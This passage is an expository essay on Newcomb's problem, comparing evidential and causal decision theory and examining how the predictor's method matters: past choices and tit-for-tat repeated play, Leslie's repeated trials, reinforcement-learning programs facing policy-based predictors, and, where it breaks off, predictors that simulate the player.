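# Newcomb's problem and its predictor: past choices, simulation and other evidence

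## Newcomb's problem and what it leaves open about the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how someone with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. In front of you are a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and you keep what's inside. A predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this and that the predictor is usually right, but you don't know what it forecast.

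The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party through their mutual friend Martin David Kruskal. Nozick published it in 1969. People still disagree about it. In a Guardian poll of 31,854 readers, 53.5 per cent were one-boxers, and a two-boxing columnist in the New Statesman (2025) thought that majority was badly wrong.

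Nozick's story leaves out how the predictor makes its forecast. Much of the argument about what you should do doesn't depend on this detail, but some of it does.

### Two arguments from one table

Write M for the $1,000,000 and K for the $1,000. The payoffs are then:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | M | 0 |
| You two-box | M + K | K |

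Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten. Then nine in ten people who take only the opaque box find the million, while nine in ten who take both boxes get only the visible $1,000. One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. If you want money, you would rather be in the first group, and you join it by taking one box.

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that, by the time you choose, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you M + K instead of M, and if it isn't, you get K instead of nothing. You are K better off either way, so the argument doesn't depend on the averages. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world, and "never choose a dominated option" seems about as safe as a rule of choice can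 be.

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that dominance depends on how the columns are labelled. If the labels are "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong", the top row still reads M and 0, but the bottom row now reads K and M + K. Neither row is better in both columns, so neither dominates, though the boxes are unchanged. With a 90 per cent chance of being in the first column, you would obviously take M over K.

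Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. In the right table, therefore, the states at the head of the columns must be independent of the acts, a rule Wolfgang Schwarz gives in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

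"Independent" can mean causally or probabilistically independent here. In the original table, the columns are causally independent of your act, because the forecast is already in the past, but they are not probabilistically independent of it, because the forecast was probably one-boxing if you one-box. In the relabelled table, the columns are probabilistically independent of your act, because the predictor is equally likely to be right whichever act you choose. They are not causally independent of it, because once the forecast is fixed, your act determines whether it is right.

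### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes with probability. You choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. To find it, you weight each payoff by the probability of the forecast given that you perform the act in question. Let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that its forecast is right, given the choice you actually make, and the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Then the value of each act is

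V(one-box) = R × M + (1 − R) × 0 = RM

V(two-box) = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = (1 − R)M + K

At R = 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, the averages from before. In general, one-boxing has the higher average when RM > (1 − R)M + K, which rearranges to (2R − 1)M > K. With the usual sums, R only has to be above 0.5005, so the predictor can be hardly better than a coin toss. Even if the million shrinks to $10,000, the threshold only rises to 0.55.

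R has to be a probability given the choice, not just an overall success rate. If 90 per cent of people one-box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time. But it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so everyone finds the million, and EDT favours taking both boxes. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this kind of worry in 1975.

Causal decision theory (CDT) goes with causation. You choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Let p be your probability, before you act, that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The expected utilities are

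U(one-box) = p × M + (1 − p) × 0 = pM

U(two-box) = p × (M + K) + (1 − p) × K = pM + K

The same p appears on both lines because your act cannot change a forecast that has already been made. Two-boxing is ahead by K for every value of p, so you don't need to know p, and R does not enter the calculation. With a better predictor, you might change your opinion about what is in the opaque box, but two-boxing would still yield $1,000 more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argues that this holds even when the predictor is certain to be right. The one-boxer is then sure to get M, but he would still have done better by taking both boxes.

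Nozick offered another case with the same causal structure, retold by Schmidtz and Wright, that bears on whether it is sensible to ignore so strong a correlation. Joe knows that either Stu or Tom is his father. Stu died of an inheritable disease, and the genes behind it also incline people towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he notices that choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father, and so that he is unlikely to have inherited the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to pick a career on that basis, since Joe's choice can't change who his father is.

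One-boxers reply that, in Newcomb's problem at least, they end up with the money. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people, and that a choice can be rational even if someone has arranged to pay people for making the other one. Schmidtz and Wright say they would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal influence on the opaque box, but if they couldn't rule out such an influence, they would have reason to take only the opaque one. On their view, not knowing how the prediction works is itself a reason to one-box.

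Writers also disagree about how large R must be for the problem to pose a real dilemma. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time, and he called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees and thinks many people would still one-box at 60 per cent. He is surely right that anyone who one-boxes on EDT's grounds must also one-box at 60 per cent, and he notes that much of the later literature assumes only 90 per cent.

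### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

So far the question has been which act to perform once the boxes are in front of you. You could instead ask which policy to have. A policy is a rule for choosing that you bring to the problem, and it may assign probabilities to the acts. A policy is *ex ante* optimal if it is the best one as judged before you meet the problem.

Suppose the prediction depends on your policy, so that becoming a one-boxer makes a prediction of one-boxing likely. A policy of one-boxing then earns RM on average, and a policy of two-boxing earns (1 − R)M + K. For a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives these averages as $750,000 and $251,000. EDT uses the same formulas, but here the policy comes before the prediction and helps cause the contents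 of the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes.

A lot depends on that supposition, though. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that reads your DNA at birth. At any time after your birth, under CDT you should two-box even when you are choosing a policy, since nothing you resolve to do will affect what the predictor read. They judge what is *ex ante* optimal by an evidential standard, under which one-boxing is still optimal.

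Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow either CDT or EDT, and asks which would leave people richer on average. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing forecast when people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains them K and costs them ΔM, so it does better only if Δ is smaller than K/M, or 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy R whichever theory people follow, Δ equals 2R − 1, and CDT does better only if R is below the familiar threshold of 0.5005. But if the predictor relies on age, sex and education, which don't change when people switch decision theories, Δ is zero and CDT leaves people richer. Such a predictor could have had an R of 0.9 before the policy-maker intervened.

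Policy reasoning and EDT are easy to confuse because both lead to one-boxing in the standard case. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, found that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make the million likely to be there, and many agreed that the same reasoning would have them take one box even if both boxes were transparent. EDT recommends taking both in that variant, because once you can see what is in the boxes, your choice is no longer evidence about their contents.

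Functional decision theory (FDT) applies a similar idea at the moment of choice. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is carried out. If both the forecast and your act depend on that output, you one-box, even if you made no commitment beforehand.

### What counts as a genuine Newcomb problem

Many writers leave the conditions of the problem implicit. Neal lists thirteen, including that the predictor must be part of the physical world rather than a being that sees the future. A few of the others matter a great deal to the question of how the predictor works.

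The predictor examines you, makes its forecast and fills the boxes, and cannot change them afterwards. You start to deliberate only after that, in a room with pencil, paper and ample time. If you deliberated earlier, your deliberation might causally influence the forecast, and the clash between EDT and CDT could disappear. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, resist this separation of deliberation from prediction. They compare a rational decision to a golf swing, which needs its follow-through to be effective, and treat the choice as part of a process that began before the prediction. Neal objects that people sometimes reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. That seems right, but a good enough predictor might foresee the reconsidering too.

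The problem also assumes that you care only about the money from this one episode. You don't want to influence what a predictor will expect of you next time, help other participants, or save the predictor money. Neal thinks this probably means that nobody can take part more than once, so repeated play is a different problem.

The condition that does the most work is about what you know. Nothing you know may change the chance that the prediction is right, given your choice. If B stands for everything you know, down to the city you live in and the headache you have today, then

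Pr(prediction right | you one-box, and B) = Pr(prediction right | you two-box, and B) = R

Without this, the EDT calculation above isn't legitimate. R comes from the predictor's record with people in general, while EDT uses probabilities given everything you know, including what you know about yourself. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, you might suspect that you are among the 10 per cent it gets wrong, and that suspicion is harder to sustain at 99.99 per cent. In the extreme case, you know enough to work out the forecast before choosing. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about the forecast (the choice is "screened off"), and even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

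The condition can easily fail when participants randomise. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but can't foresee the outcome of anyone's random draw. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so R is 0.8. If you have settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8, you can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Your probability that the prediction is right is then 1 if you one-box and 0 if you two-box, rather than 0.8. Nozick avoided this difficulty by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal considers that restriction unmotivated, though he also thinks that participants in the standard problem have no reason to randomise.

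### One accuracy, many methods

None of this settles who or what the predictor is. Slate lists a genie, an alien, a mind-scanning supercomputer and God as possibilities. Neal argues that an earlier list of conditions, by James Joyce, restricts the predictor's methods too much by having it examine brain states.

Predictors that use very different methods can all have an R of 0.9. The predictor might forecast that you will do whatever you did last time, and you might switch one time in ten. It might run a faithful simulation of you four times in five and toss a coin otherwise. It might know only which of two equally large groups you belong to, where nine in ten people in one group take one box and nine in ten in the other take both. Or it might have a description of your decision procedure and prove what the procedure will output, going wrong only when the description is faulty, say one time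 in ten. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Newcomb's Problem* gives a picture that fits this last predictor, in which a single logical fact about your decision algorithm underlies both the forecast and your choice.

Nozick names none of these methods in his story, and some philosophers distrust it for that reason. José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, challenges those who think the problem counts against EDT to describe a case in full and explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. To meet that challenge, you have to pick a method and check whether the problem's conditions still hold under it.

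## Predicting from past choices: Newcomb's problem as a repeated game

A last-choice predictor uses the crudest of these methods, forecasting that you will do whatever you did last time. Suppose you play Newcomb's problem with it every morning. If you took only the opaque box yesterday, it puts M in that box today, and if you took both boxes, it leaves the opaque box empty. On the first morning there is no earlier choice to use, so we assume the predictor fills the box.

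Such a predictor needs a record of past choices and a lot of money, but no brain scanner or supernatural powers. It therefore meets part of Bermúdez's challenge, because its method is not mysterious. But you may not still be facing Newcomb's problem when you play against it, and the best way to play every morning may tell you nothing about how to play once.

### The same table as a prisoner's dilemma

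Replacing the forecast with yesterday's choice changes only the labels on the columns.

| | You one-boxed yesterday (box full) | You two-boxed yesterday (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box today | M | 0 |
| You two-box today | M + K | K |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same pattern of payoffs. In it, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one-boxing counts as cooperating and two-boxing as defecting, and a full box counts as cooperation by the predictor and an empty one as defection, the table gives your side of a prisoner's dilemma.

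Steven Brams and several others had noticed in the 1970s that the prisoners' dilemma and Newcomb's problem were related. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and claimed that they are the same problem. In his version, each of two prisoners may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his own thousand alone. Neither can affect whether he gets his million. So each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. For Lewis, it doesn't matter when the prediction happens or whether anyone thinks of it as a prediction, as long as the prisoner's choice has no effect on it. The two prisoners are rough replicas of each other, so the choice of one is some evidence about the choice of the other.

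Lewis's claim is about a single play, and other philosophers have disputed it. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some versions qualify, namely those in which the predictor, too, prefers correctly predicting one-boxing to correctly predicting two-boxing. A predictor who cares only about being right doesn't fit, because it likes both outcomes equally and isn't tempted to leave the box empty for a one-boxer. To get a full prisoner's dilemma, you could suppose that the predictor pays the million itself and that your one-boxing is worth more than a million to it. It then saves money by leaving the box empty whatever you do, but it still prefers a full box and a one-boxer to an empty box and a two-boxer.

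Bermúdez objects on different grounds. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma has the structure of Newcomb's problem only if the prisoners know they are similar enough to simulate each other, and that if they know this, they are no longer in a genuine prisoner's dilemma. He also thinks that choosing against a fixed environment differs in kind from choosing against another chooser. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that Lewis never needed the prisoners to be confident of their similarity, since his argument requires only a predictor barely better than chance. He adds that Newcomb's problem is enough like a game that two of them side by side count as a game.

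These disputes matter less for the last-choice predictor, which has no preferences and just follows a rule. The rule matches tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Similarly, the predictor fills the box in the first round and afterwards fills it only if you took just that box in the round before.

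### When one-boxing pays

Against a predictor that plays tit-for-tat, one-boxing today costs you K, because you leave the transparent box behind, but it also ensures that tomorrow's opaque box will hold M instead of nothing.

How much tomorrow's money counts depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that you give to the next round relative to this one. Call it δ. You may discount tomorrow because you are impatient, or because the game might end tonight, in which case δ is the chance that it goes on. One-boxing pays when

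δM > K, that is, when δ > K/M = 0.001

So a chance of another round greater than one in a thousand is enough reason to leave the $1,000. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, instead put $10,000 in the opaque box, because he found it hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. With his amounts, the threshold is one in ten.

You might suspect that this comparison leaves something out, since what you do tomorrow affects the day after, and so on. It doesn't. Let x(n) be 1 if you one-box in round n and 0 if you two-box, with x(0) = 1 because the first box is full. In round n you receive

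M × x(n − 1) + K × (1 − x(n))

Each x(n) appears twice in your total winnings, costing you K in round n and bringing you M in the next round. Valued from round n, one-boxing therefore adds δM − K to the total, regardless of your earlier and later choices. If δ is above the threshold, one-boxing is the better choice in each round considered on its own, so you don't need a long-term plan or any faith in your future self.

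If the game repeats forever, always one-boxing is worth M/(1 − δ) and always two-boxing is worth M + K/(1 − δ). The two-boxer gets M only once, because the box is full only on the first morning.

Now let the predictor make mistakes. Suppose the box follows your last choice only with probability R, and otherwise gets the opposite filling. (For a player who always makes the same choice, this R is the predictor's accuracy.) If you one-box today, tomorrow's box is full with probability R. If you two-box, it is full with probability 1 − R. One-boxing therefore raises the chance of tomorrow's million by 2R − 1, and it pays when

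δ(2R − 1)M > K

| Discount factor | One-boxing pays if R is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.75 |

In the top row, where tomorrow counts as much as today, the condition is (2R − 1)M > K, which is also EDT's condition for one-boxing in a single play. Lewis finds the same threshold for his prisoners when he lets the reliability differ between the two acts. EDT then favours declining the thousand if the average of the two reliabilities exceeds (1 + K/M)/2, or 0.5005.

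The two calculations agree because both weigh K against the same difference in the chance of a million. In the single play, taking one box is evidence that the million is already there, but it doesn't cause it to be there. In the repeated game, taking one box today raises the chance of finding a million tomorrow. A follower of CDT ignores the evidence in the single play but has to count the effect in the repeated game, so he takes one box every morning as long as another morning is likely enough.

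### The predictor's record depends on the player

A last-choice predictor is right whenever a player repeats his previous choice. If he always one-boxes or always two-boxes, it is right every day after the first. If he alternates, it is wrong every time. The day after he two-boxes, the opaque box is empty and he takes only that box. The day after he one-boxes, it contains the million and he takes both boxes. He therefore collects $1,001,000 every second day and nothing on the other days.

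This averages $500,500 a round, about half of what steady one-boxing earns. Game theorists usually define the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that two rounds of mutual cooperation are worth more than one round of exploiting the other player and one of being exploited. Here that condition is 2M > M + K, which holds as long as M is larger than K.

If you ignore discounting, the formula for the payoff in each round implies that your long-run average depends only on how often you one-box, whatever the order. If you one-box in a fraction f of the rounds, you average fM + (1 − f)K. Any player who one-boxes half the time therefore averages the same amount as the alternator.

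| Player | Average per round | Share of predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | all |
| Always two-boxes | $1,000 | all |
| Repeats the last choice nine times in ten, otherwise switches | $500,500 | nine in ten |
| Tosses a coin each morning | $500,500 | half |
| Alternates | $500,500 | none |

The last three players all one-box half the time and earn the same, although the predictor predicts one of them very well and is always wrong about another. What you should do in this game depends on how reliably the box's contents follow your last choice, not on the predictor's accuracy. The contents may follow that choice perfectly even when every forecast is wrong.

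In Nozick's story, the predictor's record is meant to impress you because it reflects the predictor's ability. A last-choice predictor's record depends instead on how often you repeat your previous choice. You can make it fail whenever you like by switching, so you will know in advance which day it will fail.

### When you know which round is the last

If you know there will be exactly ten rounds, you take both boxes on the tenth morning, because no later box depends on your choice and only K is at stake. On the ninth morning, your choice still decides whether the tenth box holds a million, so you take only one box. The same reasoning applies to every earlier morning.

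If you one-box for nine rounds and two-box in the tenth, you earn $10,001,000, because the predictor bases its last prediction on your ninth choice and wrongly predicts that you will one-box again. One-boxing in all ten rounds would earn you $10,000,000, and two-boxing in all ten would earn you $1,010,000.

A known last round undermines cooperation far more when both players are strategic. Both will defect in the tenth round, because neither has anything further to gain from the other's goodwill. Both can foresee this, and since nothing they do in the ninth round will change it, they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. The argument assumes that both players are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. Cooperation unravels because each player adjusts to what the other is going to do. The last-choice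 predictor never looks ahead, so the unravelling stops after one step.

A better predictor would bring the unravelling back, even if it had no interests of its own. Suppose it can foresee what you will do each morning, and you follow CDT. It foresees that you will take both boxes on the tenth morning and leaves the box empty, whatever you did on the ninth. Your ninth choice therefore can't affect the tenth box, and the ninth box has already been filled or left empty, so you take both that day as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier morning, so you two-box on all ten and earn $10,000, when you would have made about a thousand times as much against the notebook. Someone who follows EDT one-boxes every morning against the better predictor, including the last, and gets $10,000,000.

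Repetition therefore gives causal decision theorists a reason to one-box only if their choices in earlier rounds affect the contents of later boxes. They have no such reason, however often they meet the same predictor, if it has a better way of forecasting than looking at past choices.

### What you know about today's box

If the last-choice predictor always predicts that a player will repeat yesterday's choice, a player who remembers that choice knows what is in the opaque box today. He is then playing the version with two transparent boxes, in which EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes if only today's money counts.

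The same holds if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If you one-boxed yesterday, you believe the box is full with probability R. Today's choice doesn't change that probability, because the predictor used only yesterday's choice, which you already know. This knowledge screens off today's choice from the prediction, so EDT and CDT no longer conflict. Both tell you to one-box when δ(2R − 1)M > K, and to two-box on a morning you know is the last.

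You can be almost certain that the prediction will be right and still have no Newcomb problem. Someone who has one-boxed for years and has no intention of stopping is sure that the box is full and that she will take only that box, so she is sure that the prediction is correct. But if she took both boxes today, the box would be just as full. Sobel made a similar point against Lewis in 1985, as Badici recounts. A prisoner may be nearly certain what he will do, and nearly certain on separate grounds that the other prisoner will do the same, without regarding his own choice as a sign of the other's. Badici accepts that there are such cases but thinks they don't count against Lewis, because the other prisoner is a replica only if he reasons the same way, and these prisoners merely happen to make the same choice.

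In a footnote about transparent boxes, Neal describes two rules that make prediction odd when the player can see the contents. If a player takes both boxes when the million is there and only one when it isn't, no prediction about him can be correct. If he takes one box when the million is there and both when it isn't, every prediction is correct, because the prediction leads him to fulfil it. Against a last-choice predictor, a player following the first rule is the alternator, while one following the second repeats his choice from the day before. The repeater gets a million a day if he starts with a full box. If he starts with an empty one, he gets $1,000 a day until he once gives up the $1,000 by taking only the empty box.

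The conflict between EDT and CDT returns only if the player can't remember past choices. Suppose you have played for years, you make the same choice as the day before nine times in ten, this is your last round, and you can't remember what you did yesterday. If you one-box now, you probably one-boxed yesterday too, so the million is probably there. EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, exactly as in the standard problem with R at 0.9, while CDT recommends taking both boxes. This works only if nothing else you know reveals yesterday's choice. A strong inclination before choosing could reveal it, if you think you felt the same inclination yesterday.

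So a prediction based on past choices can create a real Newcomb problem, but only for a player who has forgotten those choices and has no future rounds to care about.

### From the repeated game back to a single play

Some one-boxers use the repeated game to argue informally for one-boxing in the original problem. They say Newcomb's problem contains a loop in which your decision determines the prediction and the prediction determines what you are deciding between. You can unroll the loop by having the predictor work only from past data. For its forecasts to remain good, the past must also determine what you do, so suppose your decision is to set up a bot, a simple program that makes the same choice in every round. You are then choosing whether a bot that always cooperates or one that always defects will play against tit-for-tat. The cooperating bot does better. Cooperating is one-boxing,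 so the argument concludes that when you roll the loop up again, you should one-box in the original problem.

The opening step already assumes a lot. In the standard story, your decision doesn't cause the prediction, because the predictor has finished before you start to deliberate. If the prediction is accurate, that may be because something earlier, such as your character or the state of your brain, influences both the prediction and the choice. On a two-boxer's view, the two have a common cause and don't form a loop.

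The repeated game then replaces the choice you are about to make with one you made earlier. The prediction stays the same, at least if you choose consistently, but the order of events is reversed. In the original problem, the predictor fills the box before you make the choice it is supposed to match, whereas in the repeated game you make that choice first. CDT gives different advice in the two cases because of this difference, so nobody who follows CDT will agree that the substitution leaves the problem intact.

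The comparison of the bots is correct for any game of more than one round. Over n rounds starting with a full box, the cooperating bot earns nM and the defecting bot earns M + nK. The cooperating bot is ahead by $998,000 at n = 2 but behind by $1,000 at n = 1. Its advantage comes entirely from rounds after the first, and the original problem has only one round.

Another difficulty is that you set up your bot before the game starts, when the predictor has none of the bot's choices to go by. Causal decision theorists can accept committing to one-boxing that early. They deny that you should one-box once the boxes are full, and the argument with the bots doesn't address that situation.

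A one-boxer can reply that the real choice was the earlier one, when you chose a policy, and that your act in front of the boxes only carries it out. On this view, the predictor in the single play learns your policy by some means other than a notebook but still responds to it, so you should choose the policy that does best. Spohn holds a partly similar view, which Neal reports and rejects. He thinks that you have in effect decided before the prediction, even if you have never heard of the problem, because your later deliberation only brings out a view already latent in you.

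The reply is coherent and close to what FDT recommends, but it makes the repeated game unnecessary. If you are choosing a policy, and the prediction depends on that policy, then one-boxing is best even in a single play, without appeal to tit-for-tat. But if you can still revise your policy after the predictor has read it, the two-boxer's argument applies to the revision. The repeated game illustrates well how a policy can be worth following, but it can't show whether you are choosing a policy.

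Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, starts from the same comparison but draws a different conclusion. He borrows from game theory the result that you should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely and defect in one that occurs once. He infers that you should one-box in an indefinitely repeated Newcomb problem and two-box in a single one. He thinks that Nozick's description could fit either version, and that each answer seems plausible to people who have the matching version in mind.

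Schmidt-Petri is right about what to do against a predictor that plays tit-for-tat. The result is weaker when both players are strategic, because an indefinitely repeated dilemma can sustain either cooperation or endless defection, and something has to select between them. His explanation of people's intuitions is more doubtful. The usual story contains a long series of games, but different people play them. In Mackie's version, for example, the predictor has been right about everyone who has played so far, and now it is your turn. One-boxers who argue from EDT explicitly calculate the value of a single play. If Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis were correct, many of them should change their minds when told clearly that there will be no second round, which would be easy to test.

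He also offers an explanation of the predictor's success that doesn't require supernatural powers. Because the dilemma is symmetrical, two players who both want to maximise their payoffs will act alike, so the prediction will match the choice. This would explain the success of a predictor who meets only people who reason in the same way. But as Neal points out, if all participants were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and predicting it would be trivial. In a proper Newcomb problem, some people take one box and others take two, and the predictor is usually right about both groups.

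Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, also explains the appeal of one-boxing by cooperation, but without assuming repeated play. She suggests that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma attracts people because the two players can together bring about an outcome they could agree on. One-boxing appeals to people because they naturally, but wrongly, assume that they and the predictor have the same kind of joint power. Her account has the advantage of applying to a single play, which is what most people think they are considering.

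According to Neal, Mackie also considered repeated play and regarded it as contrary to the spirit of the problem. Neal's conditions exclude it too. It makes sense to exclude repeated play because future rounds give a two-boxer a causal reason to take one box, so a problem that includes them no longer separates the two theories.

### Twenty thousand earlier trials

Earlier rounds can also serve purely as evidence of how good the predictor is. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), Leslie imagines that he has faced the boxes twenty thousand times before, each time deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. In the opaque box he always found a message from a "Professor Laplace" with the professor's prediction of his choice, and the prediction was always right.

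This record is stronger evidence for Leslie than the statistics about other people in the usual story, because it is about him. He therefore has little reason to suspect that he is one of the people the predictor gets wrong.

Leslie's record also rules out a predictor who simply copied his previous choice. If Leslie chose at random, with even odds, in only twenty of the rounds, such a predictor would have had less than one chance in a million of getting all twenty right. Leslie would have learned much less if he had one-boxed twenty thousand times and found the million every time, because the professor might have been reading his mind, copying his last choice or filling the box for everybody.

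A steady one-boxer could test how the professor predicts by taking both boxes once. If the million is still there, the professor failed to foresee the change, and if the million is then missing in the next round, he is probably going by past choices. If the million is missing the first time, he probably foresaw the change. Against a predictor who goes by the last choice, the test costs $999,000, because the player gains an extra $1,000 in that round and loses the million in the next.

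Leslie thinks that so strong a record is grounds for taking only the opaque box, and he explains the record by supposing that the professor has a very accurate computer model of him. His reasoning doesn't depend on there being a twenty-thousand-and-second round. A two-boxer can accept the whole record, agree that the opaque box is almost certainly empty if he takes both, and still say that taking both gets him $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box would have. If this is his last game, the tit-for-tat argument doesn't give him a reason to take one box either. Writers who appeal to "repeated play" therefore need to say whether the repetitions are supposed to show that the predictor is reliable or to make one-boxing profitable.

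### Learning against a predictor of policies

A last-choice predictor responds to your previous choice, while the predictor in many of the arguments above responds to your current policy. You can also repeat the game with a policy-based predictor, but it has a quite different effect on a player who learns from experience.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), worked out what happens. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The programs they study estimate how much reward each act brings, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, occasionally try the others, and adjust their estimates to the rewards they receive. A program's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts at a given time.

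In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the program's current policy is to one-box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. It knows the policy but can't foresee the individual draw. With the usual sums, the average rewards are

one-boxing: pM

two-boxing: pM + K

and the policy as a whole earns

p × pM + (1 − p) × (pM + K) = pM + (1 − p)K

The best policy is therefore always to one-box. This is also what a player who draws afresh each morning would average against the last-choice predictor. (Bell and colleagues use 10 and 5 in place of the million and the thousand, so that their program earns 10 a round from steady one-boxing and 5 from steady two-boxing.)

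Suppose the program one-boxes nine times in ten. It receives $900,000 on average when it one-boxes and $901,000 when it two-boxes, because the predictor fills the box equally often in both cases. Its estimates come to favour two-boxing, so it two-boxes more. The predictor then fills the box less often, and both averages fall, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. The program therefore has the same reason to lower p at every value of p, and it cannot detect that doing so reduces its winnings.

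Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every act it sometimes selects is a best act given that the policy is in force. They prove that if a program comes to almost always choose the act with the highest estimated payoff, and its estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, then it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always two-box. One-boxing would be the best policy, but if a program adopted it, accurate estimates would show a higher payoff for two-boxing.

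The theorem doesn't guarantee that a program will settle down, and in some other problems the program doesn't. The theorem also assumes that the program never stops trying both acts. A program that stopped experimenting while it was one-boxing might one-box for ever, because it would never find out that two-boxing gains an extra $1,000. In some problems, learning does lead to the best policy. When a program plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows its policy, the best it can do is mix the three moves evenly, and some programs learn to do so.

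The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Here the predictor fills the box without knowing when the program will try two-boxing. The trials therefore work as a randomised experiment that measures only what the act causes, and the program learns to choose as CDT recommends. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the player can't randomise unpredictably. The predictor then foresees the trials as reliably as any other choice. The average rewards match those that EDT calculates, so the program should learn to one-box whenever R is above 0.5005. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports earlier experiments that are consistent with this. In a version of Newcomb's problem for robots, standard learning programs ended up choosing the act with the highest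 expected utility, and the paper suggests using causal decision theory where that isn't wanted.

Against the last-choice predictor, a program of the same kind would also learn to one-box if it keeps track of its last choice and gives the next round a weight above K/M. The box's contents then depend only on a past act, which these programs can learn about. A program that gave weight only to the current round would go back to taking both boxes. So the same learning method leads to different choices depending on whether the predictor responds to the last act, the present act or the present policy.

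Bell and colleagues think the version in which the predictor responds to policy is the realistic one for computer programs, because someone with access to the source code can work out the probabilities even if the draws look random. They also give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving may do well in such a trial, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time to each trip. But once a whole fleet is known to drive carefully, people start to cut in front of it, and trips take much longer than in the trial, which didn't measure the effect of being known as a careful driver.

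A program could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. It would compare the average from steady one-boxing, M, with the average from steady two-boxing, K, and choose one-boxing. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility, and they think it remains to be seen how practical the approach is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their theorem as a reason to try it. A policy learner itself commits to a choice for many rounds and then looks at the total, which the argument with the bots did by stipulation.

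## When it is reasonable to assume that the predictor simulates you

A predictor with no record of your past choices could simulate you, a method Lewis called the predictive process "par excellence". In his example, you predict whether he will take his thousand dollars by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament, and watching whether it takes the thousand.

For Lewis, a replica of him could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working 1:148 scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The bits and beads look nothing like him, but they count if their states correspond to his in the right way. He also accepted poor replicas, since even they have some predictive power, and he counted his fellow prisoner as a replica.

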